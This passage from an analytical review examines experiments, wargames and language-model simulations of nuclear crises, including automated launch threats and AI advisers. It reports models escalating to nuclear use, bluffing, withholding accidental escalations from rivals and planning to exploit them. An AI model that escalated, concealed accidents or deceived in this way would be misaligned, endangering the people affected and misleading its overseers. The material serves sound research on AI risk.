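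Hesitation and retaliation may occur at different stages of a crisis. The professionals had to deal with an attack, perhaps without knowing what the machine would do next, while the national security experts were judging what a rival deserved after soldiers had died. A government could therefore be slow to act during an AI-driven attack and retaliate harshly afterwards.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

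A state can also deliberately use a machine to send a signal. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the leader making it would probably die in that war. Handing the decision to a computer might make the threat more believable, because fear of death would not stop a computer from launching. The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the link to the leadership was dead, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own version.

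Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

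The researchers ran the experiment on 800 British adults in September 2023 and on about 1,060 more in February 2024. The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence for the second group because it might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 they put both versions of the threat to 117 members of the British parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 members of parliament |
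|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear change | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake, even if NATO holds back | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

Automation therefore made the threat more believable to the public but not to the politicians, who nevertheless became less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in charge, the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses, since the survey had no question about their reasons. Each politician also read both versions, which may have encouraged some to look for a difference.

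A threat should work by making defiance more dangerous than giving way. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points if NATO attacked and by 13 if it did not, so in their view attacking added no more danger than it had when Putin was in control. Yet the share strongly opposed to an attack rose from 11 to 20 per cent. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way. Or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may have frightened them so much that they did not compare the two risks. In that case, automation would be an effective threat for a reason that has little to do with credibility.

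Even in the automated version, 42 to 47 per cent of the first group supported attacking Russian forces. The effect of automation was modest, so a leader who automated a nuclear threat in the belief that it could not fail would be taking an enormous risk.

The story also spared participants the most difficult judgement, which was whether the automated system was really running. Every participant read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those who read about the automated system learned that it had been switched on. A real government might have only Putin's word for it. If it wrongly believed him, it would abandon an ally because of a machine that was not running. If it wrongly thought he was bluffing, NATO aircraft could set off a nuclear launch that no one in Moscow had decided on that day. Researchers have since used wargames to study how players act when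 they do not know whether a machine is making the other side's decisions.

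## Wargames with human players

Unlike questionnaires, wargames give players colleagues to argue with and later moves in which they face the results of their earlier choices. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University, told the Hoover Institution in an interview that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Only a few published games combine AI with a crisis between states. In most of them, the AI belonged to the rival or controlled weapons, and the players had no AI adviser.

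### A rival whose AI is a mystery

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two games with 29 players in all, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. In the scenario described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players made decisions for Green State, which has promised to defend its small ally, Orange State. Orange State has a maritime dispute with Purple State, and both Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

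CSIS randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing except for one item. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple State used AI but not how. The games tested how people behave when they know little about a rival's AI. Because neither group had an AI adviser, the games could not test whether AI helps people to read a rival.

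CSIS had scripted Purple State's moves, though the players did not know it. In the first round each player chose three responses to a crisis from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure at six levels of severity. In the second round Purple State fired cruise missiles at bases in Orange State and killed four Green State advisers. In the third it attacked Green State's own airfields, satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

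The two groups behaved much alike. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how they combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, the average severity of their first responses, or which parts of Purple State's military network they chose to attack. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation after both attacks. CSIS did notice differences in how players probed the rival and how hard they eventually hit back.

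| Players' choices | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest signals, first round | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-level probes, first round | 14 (36% of choices) | 23 (60% of choices) |
| Reply to large conventional strikes, third round | Limited strikes | More forceful, but not nuclear |

Players who knew about Purple State's AI expected its sensors and software to notice even a weak signal. Those who did not know used stronger moves to find out what Purple State could do and how determined it was. In the third round they argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard enough to stop the fighting. CSIS sees this as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, because a government may provoke a rival while only trying to learn how the rival's systems work. The games could not show whether the stronger moves would have provoked Purple State, since it was going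 to escalate whatever the players did.

Both groups wanted more surveillance but worried that Purple State's software might mistake it for preparation for an attack. CSIS thinks this unlikely, since the past events used to train the software would include a great many surveillance flights and very few wars. This argument holds only if the designers make the software account for that base rate. Engineers who are mainly afraid of missing an attack may set the alarm threshold so low that surveillance flights trigger it too.

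### What 29 players can show

Both groups in the CSIS games faced a rival with AI, so the games could show at most that knowing the details of that AI makes little difference. They cannot support CSIS's conclusion that its results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and more players would not have changed this. Testing whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous would require a third group whose rival had none, which CSIS recommends adding.

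Wargames with few players can also miss large effects. Suppose that 30 per cent of all officials would choose a forceful reply if they knew about a rival's AI, and 60 per cent would if they did not. In a game with 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, a standard statistical test would miss this doubling and give a null result about two times in three.

The differences in the table are also less reliable than they look. CSIS reported six main comparisons, and only the one for the third-round reply was significant. If AI knowledge had no effect, and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive among the six would be about 26 per cent. The figures for signals count choices, and each player made three, so a few players who liked probing could account for much of the gap. Players also discussed the crisis in their rooms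 before choosing, so one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group. The usual tests assume that players choose independently.

The discussions are still useful because they show reasoning that a real government might follow. An official who doesn't know how a rival's software will interpret a quiet signal has a reason to send a louder one. It would take a larger experiment to find out whether many officials would act on that reason.

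### When players hand decisions to machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an earlier study by the American research organisation RAND, draws on a wargame in which players commanded autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give them. Players used that choice as a signal. A commander who lets a system fire without asking permission makes his threat more believable, because he shows that he is ready to fight. He also makes an accident more likely, because he gives up the time in which somebody might notice a mistake. In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation.

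RAND argues that the danger depends on the mix of people and machines on each side. If officers make the decisions and the nearest vessels have no crew, a clash may destroy a drone and leave both governments time to talk. But software that decides when to fire on crewed ships may kill sailors before any official has considered what those ships were doing. A mismatch between the two sides could also cause trouble, because officers who pause to think may assume that the enemy is pausing too when its software has already acted.

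RAND suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker who kills people must expect a stronger response than one who destroys equipment. A government that replaces its patrol ships with drones could therefore make mistakes less harmful but also make its promise to defend an ally less convincing. However, RAND suggests that others may not see such a replacement as a weaker commitment, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

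RAND's best-known claim is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This is plausible because governments often calm a crisis by holding back, for example by keeping bombers on the ground or letting a deadline pass, and software built to detect threats may have no category for a threat that fails to appear. But RAND presents the claim as an implication for deterrence and does not list it among its players' experiences. To test it, researchers would have to show the same conciliatory move to people and to software and compare their readings.

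People set a low standard for interpreting concessions, since aggressors have read sincere ones as weakness. The kind of machine also matters, because a language model can at least process a conciliatory speech, which the software that aims a ship's guns was not built to do.

### An adviser at the table

Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop on a blockade of Taiwan included an imaginary AI adviser. It was barely a wargame by Schneider's definition, because the experts talked through a crisis and did not have to deal with the results of their moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay while officials question such an adviser could make a government lose the initiative, or give it time to examine an assumption everyone had taken for granted.

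They also expected that the adviser could reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily. Officials could reduce it by asking the adviser to attack their favoured plan or to list explanations they had overlooked. But one expert compared the adviser's presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and if officials believed it to be nearly infallible, an analyst with a good objection might keep quiet.

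Which department owns the AI adviser could also affect how a government reads a rival. The Defense Department has more money for AI than the State Department, so its system would probably be the most capable and its assumptions the most influential. Software built around weapons and troop movements would give a president much more evidence about what China's forces could do than about what its diplomats had been hinting.

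The experts had more difficulty with the rival's AI systems. They considered intelligence that China had let an AI system make an important decision without human involvement, perhaps to convince Washington that Beijing could not back down. They then found China's moves very hard to interpret, because they could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen them. The scenario also included a faked video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the American public might keep demanding a tough response even after experts had exposed the fake.

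These findings come from a single discussion, and no other group considered the same blockade without AI. The experts might have struggled just as much to read an all-human Chinese leadership. They also could not check their reading, because nobody was playing China with a secret plan that they could inspect afterwards.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wargame that the CIA ran in April 2025 with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence. Six players had to devise a response to an international crisis. Each had a working AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and chose its temperament from a list that included "pacifist", "aggressor" and "strategist".

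Every player who answered the survey afterwards agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said that it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Presumably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. It is also unclear what accuracy meant, because the countries had invented names and the model had to make up many of the details. Brennan and colleagues describe hallucination as a benefit in wargames for this reason, but plausible invention also misled the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship.

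The chat logs are better evidence than the survey because they record what people did. Only one of the six players, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, explicitly asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. Six people are too few to show how common this omission is, but the other five skipped this basic check even though they were taking part in a CIA exercise about working with AI.

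Letting players choose an assistant's temperament creates another problem. A player who already thinks the rival is hostile can pick the aggressor assistant and ask for military options, and its advice may only strengthen that belief. One player who asked it for such options got a detailed list. The underlying model also biases the advice. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often recommended negotiation even when its instructions called for a different temperament. A government's choice of model therefore partly determines the advice it will get, and the government may not realise this.

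### An automated weapon in the Taiwan Strait

Schneider and her colleagues ran the largest of these games at Stanford, with 214 experts from the armed forces, government, intelligence and universities in 48 teams. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) uses the results mainly to compare language models with human players.

Each team played senior American officials in a crisis set in 2026. Chinese maritime militia boats, civilian vessels that work for the armed forces, were crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that could run the whole group's defences. Some teams learned that the system had judged threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, and others that it had done so in 95 to 99 per cent. The researchers also randomly varied how well the crew had trained with the system.

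Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising, because a system that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 30 times as many mistakes as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. If experts ignore such a difference, telling them how reliable a machine is will do little to correct their trust in it. In the survey experiments with pictured aircraft, describing an adviser as well tested likewise barely changed how often the public followed it.

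The teams may have had good reasons, though. Those that wanted a person to approve every shot could expect that person to catch the system's mistakes, so its accuracy would matter less. Others may have thought even a 1 per cent error rate too high with so many boats nearby. The warning about null results also applies here. Forty-eight teams are a much better sample than two rooms of players, but comparing one half with the other can easily miss a moderate effect.

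In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of what the teams advised, and it had killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then varied the evidence about China's intentions, and this did change how the teams responded. Some teams read that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was moving to control the sea and air around the island. Others read that China was angry but had called for calm and withdrawn its boats.

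Experts do adjust to clear evidence about a rival's intentions. The evidence here was about as clear as it ever gets, because the teams had a report of a secret speech by the rival's leader, whose intentions analysts usually have to guess. Officials in Cold War crises misread signs that fitted two explanations equally well, a problem the Stanford teams did not face in their second move.

Teams also tended to stick to their initial approach. Those that took aggressive options in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of doing so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent for those that began with de-escalatory ones. This would fit Jervis's view that people hold on to a first reading, but it would equally fit the simpler explanation that some teams contained more hawks. Lamparth and colleagues also defined aggression broadly, including gathering foreign intelligence.

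Schneider has continued to run the games, and in the autumn of 2025 the journalist Keating took part in a version in which the players led China. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) reports that every group insisted on a person giving the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became, even though they had heard that the system was 95 per cent accurate. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. Keating's account is a participant's story and lacks the numbers needed to judge the result. A human order to fire is also only as good as the information behind it. The captain of the Vincennes gave the order himself after his crew had misidentified an airliner as a fighter.

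### A machine in the role of Russia

Officials also use wargames to practise reading an adversary, so it matters how realistic the adversary is. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. NATO had to decide whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

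When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the program responded with armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video that made the inspection look like aggression. The players disagreed about whether to continue. The attachés, and four experts on Russia who reviewed the game afterwards, found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic.

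They also found the program too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never reacted as if humiliated, and raised the pressure in small, regular steps, while Russia has at times swung between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action. Wolfe attributes this partly to the program's instructions, which penalised escalation and gave weights to Russia's institutions but did not describe Vladimir Putin's temperament. Officials who rehearse against such an opponent may wrongly expect Russia to act with the same restraint in a real crisis.

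Having experts judge the program is a sensible start, but plausible behaviour is not necessarily accurate. Many officials who knew Russia well did not expect it to invade the whole of Ukraine in 2022. If they had reviewed a simulated Russia that did so, they might have called it unrealistic. Engineers who adjust a program until experts approve may therefore build in the experts' mistakes. George Mason also had no human team playing Russia in the same scenario, so the game cannot show whether the machine was a better or worse stand-in than the people who usually play the role.

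The players complained that they could not interpret Russia's intentions. Wolfe treats this as a flaw because the program rarely explained why it had preferred one move to another, though real governments do not explain their moves to rivals either. A more serious problem is that there may have been no intention behind the moves. At one point the program proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no visible purpose, and some players felt that the program increased the pressure whatever NATO did. People already tend to see a rival's scattered acts as parts of a plan, and practice against an opponent that produces plausible but unconnected moves could make this habit worse.

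Players also cannot learn whether firmness or conciliation works better against a rival that does not respond to what they do. CSIS's scripted Purple State had the same weakness. In both games, a player who correctly judged that the rival was frightened could not have calmed it.

People caught some of the program's mistakes. It cited a treaty on safety at sea as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty provides for no such zone. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. A supervisor checking the output for obvious errors let both through. The attaché's correction is a small example of human judgement usefully differing from the machine's, and it depended on somebody in the room knowing the treaty.

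### What a wargame can establish

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) separates games that teach from games that answer questions. Among those that answer questions, designers run exploratory games once or twice to look into a new problem, and run others many times to compare the results. RAND, Carnegie and George Mason ran exploratory games. CSIS and the Stanford researchers varied one fact at a time to compare results.

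An exploratory game can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of. RAND's players found that a setting chosen as a signal could start a fight. One such game is enough to show that people might do this, but not how often they would. Officials have sometimes drawn larger conclusions from a single game. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, recounts that Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That conclusion may well have been right, but different players might have stopped before a nuclear exchange.

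Vivid games are also open to manipulation. According to PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution education project, senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played, and organisations have changed rules or leaked results to help their cause. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the simulated American fleet, and the organisers restored the ships and continued.

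Some researchers want games to become much more like experiments. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, argues that most of the self-described analytic games its two authors reviewed had too few control groups and did not properly measure chance or error. They add that games encourage players to act, while real governments often wait. They propose running far more games under controlled conditions, using AI players to make that many games possible. Panda and Reddie object that games played only by language models provide evidence about language models rather than people. They think much of a game's value lies in how people reason and influence each other, which players can explain in the discussion afterwards.

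Both sides are right, but about different questions. A government can learn a lot about how an AI adviser might mislead it by watching one team closely and asking the players what they were thinking. To find out whether such advisers make misreadings more or less common, it has to compare teams with and without one. The CSIS games produced both players' explanations and statistics, but the explanations are more convincing.

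In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because military and political questions call for different information. For example, a game may show how many ships each side would lose near Taiwan without helping anyone judge whether Beijing would start the war.

A game can reveal a misperception only if the rival has a definite intention and the players say what they think that intention is. CSIS scripted what Purple State would do and asked players about the risk of escalation, but did not report how accurately the players judged Purple State's aims. The Stanford teams were told China's intentions in their briefing, and the program that played Russia may have had no intentions. These games recorded how people responded to a rival, but not whether they understood it.

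### The experiment still to be done

No published wargame appears to have randomly assigned an AI adviser to some teams and not others. Rautenbach proposed such games in August 2025 but had no results to report. The nearest earlier attempt simulated a small battle. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules of a commercial board game so that some combat vehicles had AI to help them track what was around them. That can show how such vehicles might perform in a fight, which is much easier to judge than what a foreign government wants.

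A proper test might have one group of people play the rival under sealed instructions. In half the games they would be told to prepare an attack, and in the other half that they are frightened and want a way out. The opposing teams would all receive the same ambiguous reports, and half of them would also get an AI adviser. After each round, every player would write down the chance that the rival means to attack. The researchers could then compare these estimates with the instructions and count the false alarms and misses with and without the adviser. They would also need games in which the adviser was wrong, since otherwise a team that followed it blindly would appear to have good judgement.

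The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. Suppose that unaided teams read the rival correctly half the time and an adviser raises this to 70 per cent, a very large improvement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need more than 90 teams with the adviser and as many without. At the average size of the Stanford teams, that means over 800 experts. *AI GONE AWRY Game*, the Hoover archive's record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, apparently refers to the Stanford game and dates its sessions from August 2023 to November 2024. The published results include only 214 people.

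Shorter and simpler games would allow many more repetitions, as Rautenbach suggests, and researchers could recruit students or junior officers. But each simplification makes the game less realistic. A team with ten minutes, a short menu of options and no stake in the outcome is not much closer to a real crisis than a person filling in a questionnaire.

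## Simulations in which language models play the leaders

Testing whether players understand a rival is easier in simulations played by language models than in human wargames. A program can make each model predict the rival's move, compare the prediction with the actual move, and repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. But the rival is usually another language model, and a model that predicts other models well may still misread a government.

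### Comparisons with human players

Early studies looked mainly at how violent the models were. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best known of them in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on steering models towards restraint, describes how eight "nation agents" in that study spent a simulated fortnight choosing from 27 set actions, from negotiating to starting a war. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera's team did not measure whether the agents judged each other correctly.

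Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison by giving three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the Taiwan Strait crisis that the Stanford experts had played. Each model wrote out a whole team's discussion and then the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Like the experts, all three models responded differently depending on whether China sought to escalate the crisis or to maintain the status quo. The models could therefore use clear evidence of a rival's intentions, but the game did not test them on ambiguous evidence.

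The models were worse at portraying different kinds of people. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and teams of "strict pacifists" made much the same choices as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". These descriptions applied to the American players, not to China's leaders. Even so, a model that cannot make a pacifist act differently from a sociopath would be little help to an analyst who wants to know how a rival might behave under a more reckless president. Newer models may do better.

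A game at George Mason University, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), suggested that models can also be too cautious. GPT-4 and a team of people separately advised an American president in a crisis near Taiwan, while institute staff played China against both. The people threatened force, ordered a cyberattack and decided to escort merchant ships through a Chinese blockade, and the China team backed down. GPT-4 preferred diplomacy and never told China what would happen if it went further. The China team took this as a lack of commitment and invaded the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu.

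Yet the human team had privately decided not to fight for those islands. It told China only that taking them would be a significant escalation and that the United States would defend the main island of Taiwan. GPT-4 had advised preparing for a rapid response near the islands. The two differed more in what they told China than in what they were ready to do there, so a cautious adviser may lead a rival to underestimate a government's resolve. However, this was a single three-turn game, and the people playing China were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions.

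Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round. The students are a weak standard, though, because apparently only one group played each role, and another group might have chosen differently. Solopova and colleagues also report that the models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about adversaries.

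### Forecasting a rival's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model had to assess its rival's honesty and forecast the rival's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

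The models chose from 30 named actions, each with a score they could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a formal diplomatic protest 3, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a nuclear threat against major cities 850, and an all-out nuclear attack 1,000. A forecast's error is the difference between the scores of the expected and actual actions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
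|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Average tendency | 6 points too high | 43 points too low | 55 points too high |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts 200 or more points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Payne writes that the average errors come from open-ended games, which had no deadline, but his table gives the same figures for all 21 games. The number of forecasts behind them, roughly 650, matches the full set.

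The uneven scale makes these errors hard to interpret. Near the bottom, an error of about 85 points could mean expecting a diplomatic protest and getting strikes deep inside the country. Near the top, an 85-point error is smaller than most single steps. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but he did not compare them with people or with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move, which might have done well. In one game GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for forty turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, so the model's average error against the other models was probably higher than 97.

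GPT-5.2 mainly erred by underestimating its opponent's aggression. Its underestimates averaged 135 points, compared with 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. Taken with the figures in the table, these averages imply that about half of GPT-5.2's predictions were too low, compared with about a quarter for each of the other two. Gemini tended to exaggerate hostility. Payne suggests that this may explain its aggressive responses, which is how an escalation spiral starts.

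A government's choice of model could therefore bias its view of a rival in either direction. But some of the difference between the models may come from the opponents they faced. Gemini often faced the restrained GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 often faced two models that were more aggressive. Asking all three to forecast the same recorded games would be a fairer test.

### When a deadline changed the rival

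Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly by holding back while they escalated. It won six of its eight games with deadlines, in which it was willing to escalate much further.

GPT-5.2's rivals did not expect this. In a twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11, and its assessment was that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude's output also included the possibility that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it forecast nothing worse than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 won the game after threatening to destroy major cities.

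Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a twenty-turn game. GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and a random accident built into the simulation turned them into an all-out nuclear attack. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for bluffing. But the intention GPT-5.2 announced that turn matched the action it chose, and Gemini could not see the announcement until after making its own move.

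Another of Payne's examples is weaker evidence of misjudgement, because Gemini correctly predicted the kind of act. It forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning". The forecast was still 600 points out even before an accident again turned the warning into an all-out attack.

Although both sides knew about the deadlines, the forecasters relied on how the rival had behaved while it still had time, and gave too little weight to what it would lose by holding back on its last turns. Israel's intelligence chiefs made a similar error in 1973, when they assumed Egypt's reasons for waiting would last.

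The deadline may not have been the only cause of GPT-5.2's change. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, some of which were extreme. In one, the rival was trying to overthrow the player's government. In another, the briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive. The rules also rewarded sharp escalation late in the game, because the side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence between the two sides' actions. Real governments do not win a crisis that way, so their behaviour near a deadline may be quite different. The forecasters' reliance on past behaviour is more likely to matter outside the game than this deadline effect.

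### Bluffs, accidents and false alarms

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. Once it moved to more serious actions, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately, and that GPT-5.2, which preferred consistency and restraint, was projecting its own way of thinking onto its rival.

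If Payne is right, GPT-5.2 mistook a rival's plan for a muddle, the reverse of the common human mistake of seeing a plan behind a rival's muddles. Payne calls such projection occasional and supports it with quotations rather than a count, so its frequency is unknown. His interpretation also assumes that the reasons Claude gave for its moves were its real ones.

The briefings described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and fond of risk. Payne also found that each model's style stayed much the same whichever leader it played. If an analyst asks a model to play a rival's president, the model's decisions may therefore reflect its own habits more than the president's.

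The simulation also tested whether a model would tell its rival that an escalation was accidental. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, including a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The program informed only that model of the change. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider disclosing them to their rivals, but none ever did. In a game between two copies of Gemini, one planned to use the reputation for recklessness that its accident had given it.

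In the examples Payne quotes, the rivals treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. Whether it was an error depends on how likely an accident was. The rates in his tables imply that a model went well beyond its announced intention about 105 times, so the 46 accidents could explain at most about 44 per cent of those cases. A rival that assumed intent would have been right more often than not, but it should still have considered an accident. Payne does not report how often the models considered one.

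The models' lack of apologies for accidental escalation is firmer evidence, because it rests on a complete count. But the rules may partly explain it, since an accidental escalation could win territory and an apology won nothing. A rival also might not have believed an apology.

In one scenario, which resembled a false alarm, the players received intelligence that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Playing against Gemini, Claude pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the feared war. It opened by returning its forces to their original positions. Three turns later it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and Gemini de-escalated in response. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini accepted the same warning as true and launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn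 4.

Claude's reasoning is a good example of the security dilemma sensibility that Holmes and Wheeler hope software will encourage in leaders. But being able to explain how a rival might be frightened did not reliably stop Claude from taking actions that would frighten it. In one scenario, Claude calmed Gemini, then gradually escalated and won. In another, playing against itself, it recognised a dangerous spiral and then chose several nuclear strikes to avoid looking weak.

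### Why the models escalate

In 95 per cent of Payne's games, at least one side crossed the threshold he labels tactical nuclear use. The figure slightly overstates nuclear use, because it counts any action scoring 450 or more, and two of those actions are only threats. The result still led to an argument about why the models behave this way, and the explanation affects how far anyone should trust the models' view of a rival.

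Panda and Reddie blame the training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats, commitment and resolve at length, but there is much less writing on how to calm a war that is close to going nuclear. In Payne's study, only Gemini forecast too much aggression from rivals, although training on these texts might be expected to produce that error in all the models. Claude's forecasts were almost balanced, and GPT-5.2 forecast too little aggression.

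League and Dawson suggest in a September 2026 War on the Rocks essay that whether a crisis escalates may depend on the objective players receive. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The states avoided war, and avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the crisis went nuclear.

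They ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Besides having a different objective from Payne's, their games let players write any move, while his made players choose from a menu.

Payne's third explanation is that training on human ratings of its answers may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until a deadline made holding back equivalent to defeat. Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about why models escalate, which is nearly the reverse.

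These explanations can all be partly true. Payne's scenarios gave the players strong reasons to win, which fits League and Dawson's result. But two copies of GPT-5.2 went forty turns without using a nuclear weapon in a scenario where Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, so the goal of winning cannot explain everything. Researchers could learn more by giving several models the same crisis with and without an explicit goal, and with and without a menu.

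League and Dawson's result is a warning for analysts who ask a model to play an adversary. In the invented island crisis, an official might tell a model to play a rival determined to take the island. The model would probably act aggressively, but that would not be evidence of what the real rival wants, because the official supplied the intention.

### The same question in different words

A model's advice can also change with wording that has nothing to do with the rival. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models choices between safe and risky options with the same average payoff, described either as chances to gain something or as ways to avoid losing it. In a maritime crisis, the models chose to match the rival's move, rather than negotiate, 75 per cent of the time when the options were described in terms of losses and 45 per cent when they were described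 in terms of gains. In a border dispute, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. In a dispute over a trade route, the loss version made the models no more willing to take risks.

Like language models, people often take more risks to avoid a loss. A leader who already sees a crisis as a loss will probably describe it to the model that way, and the model may then recommend the risk the leader was inclined to take. Their agreement would come from a shared bias, so it would not be good evidence that the risk is justified.

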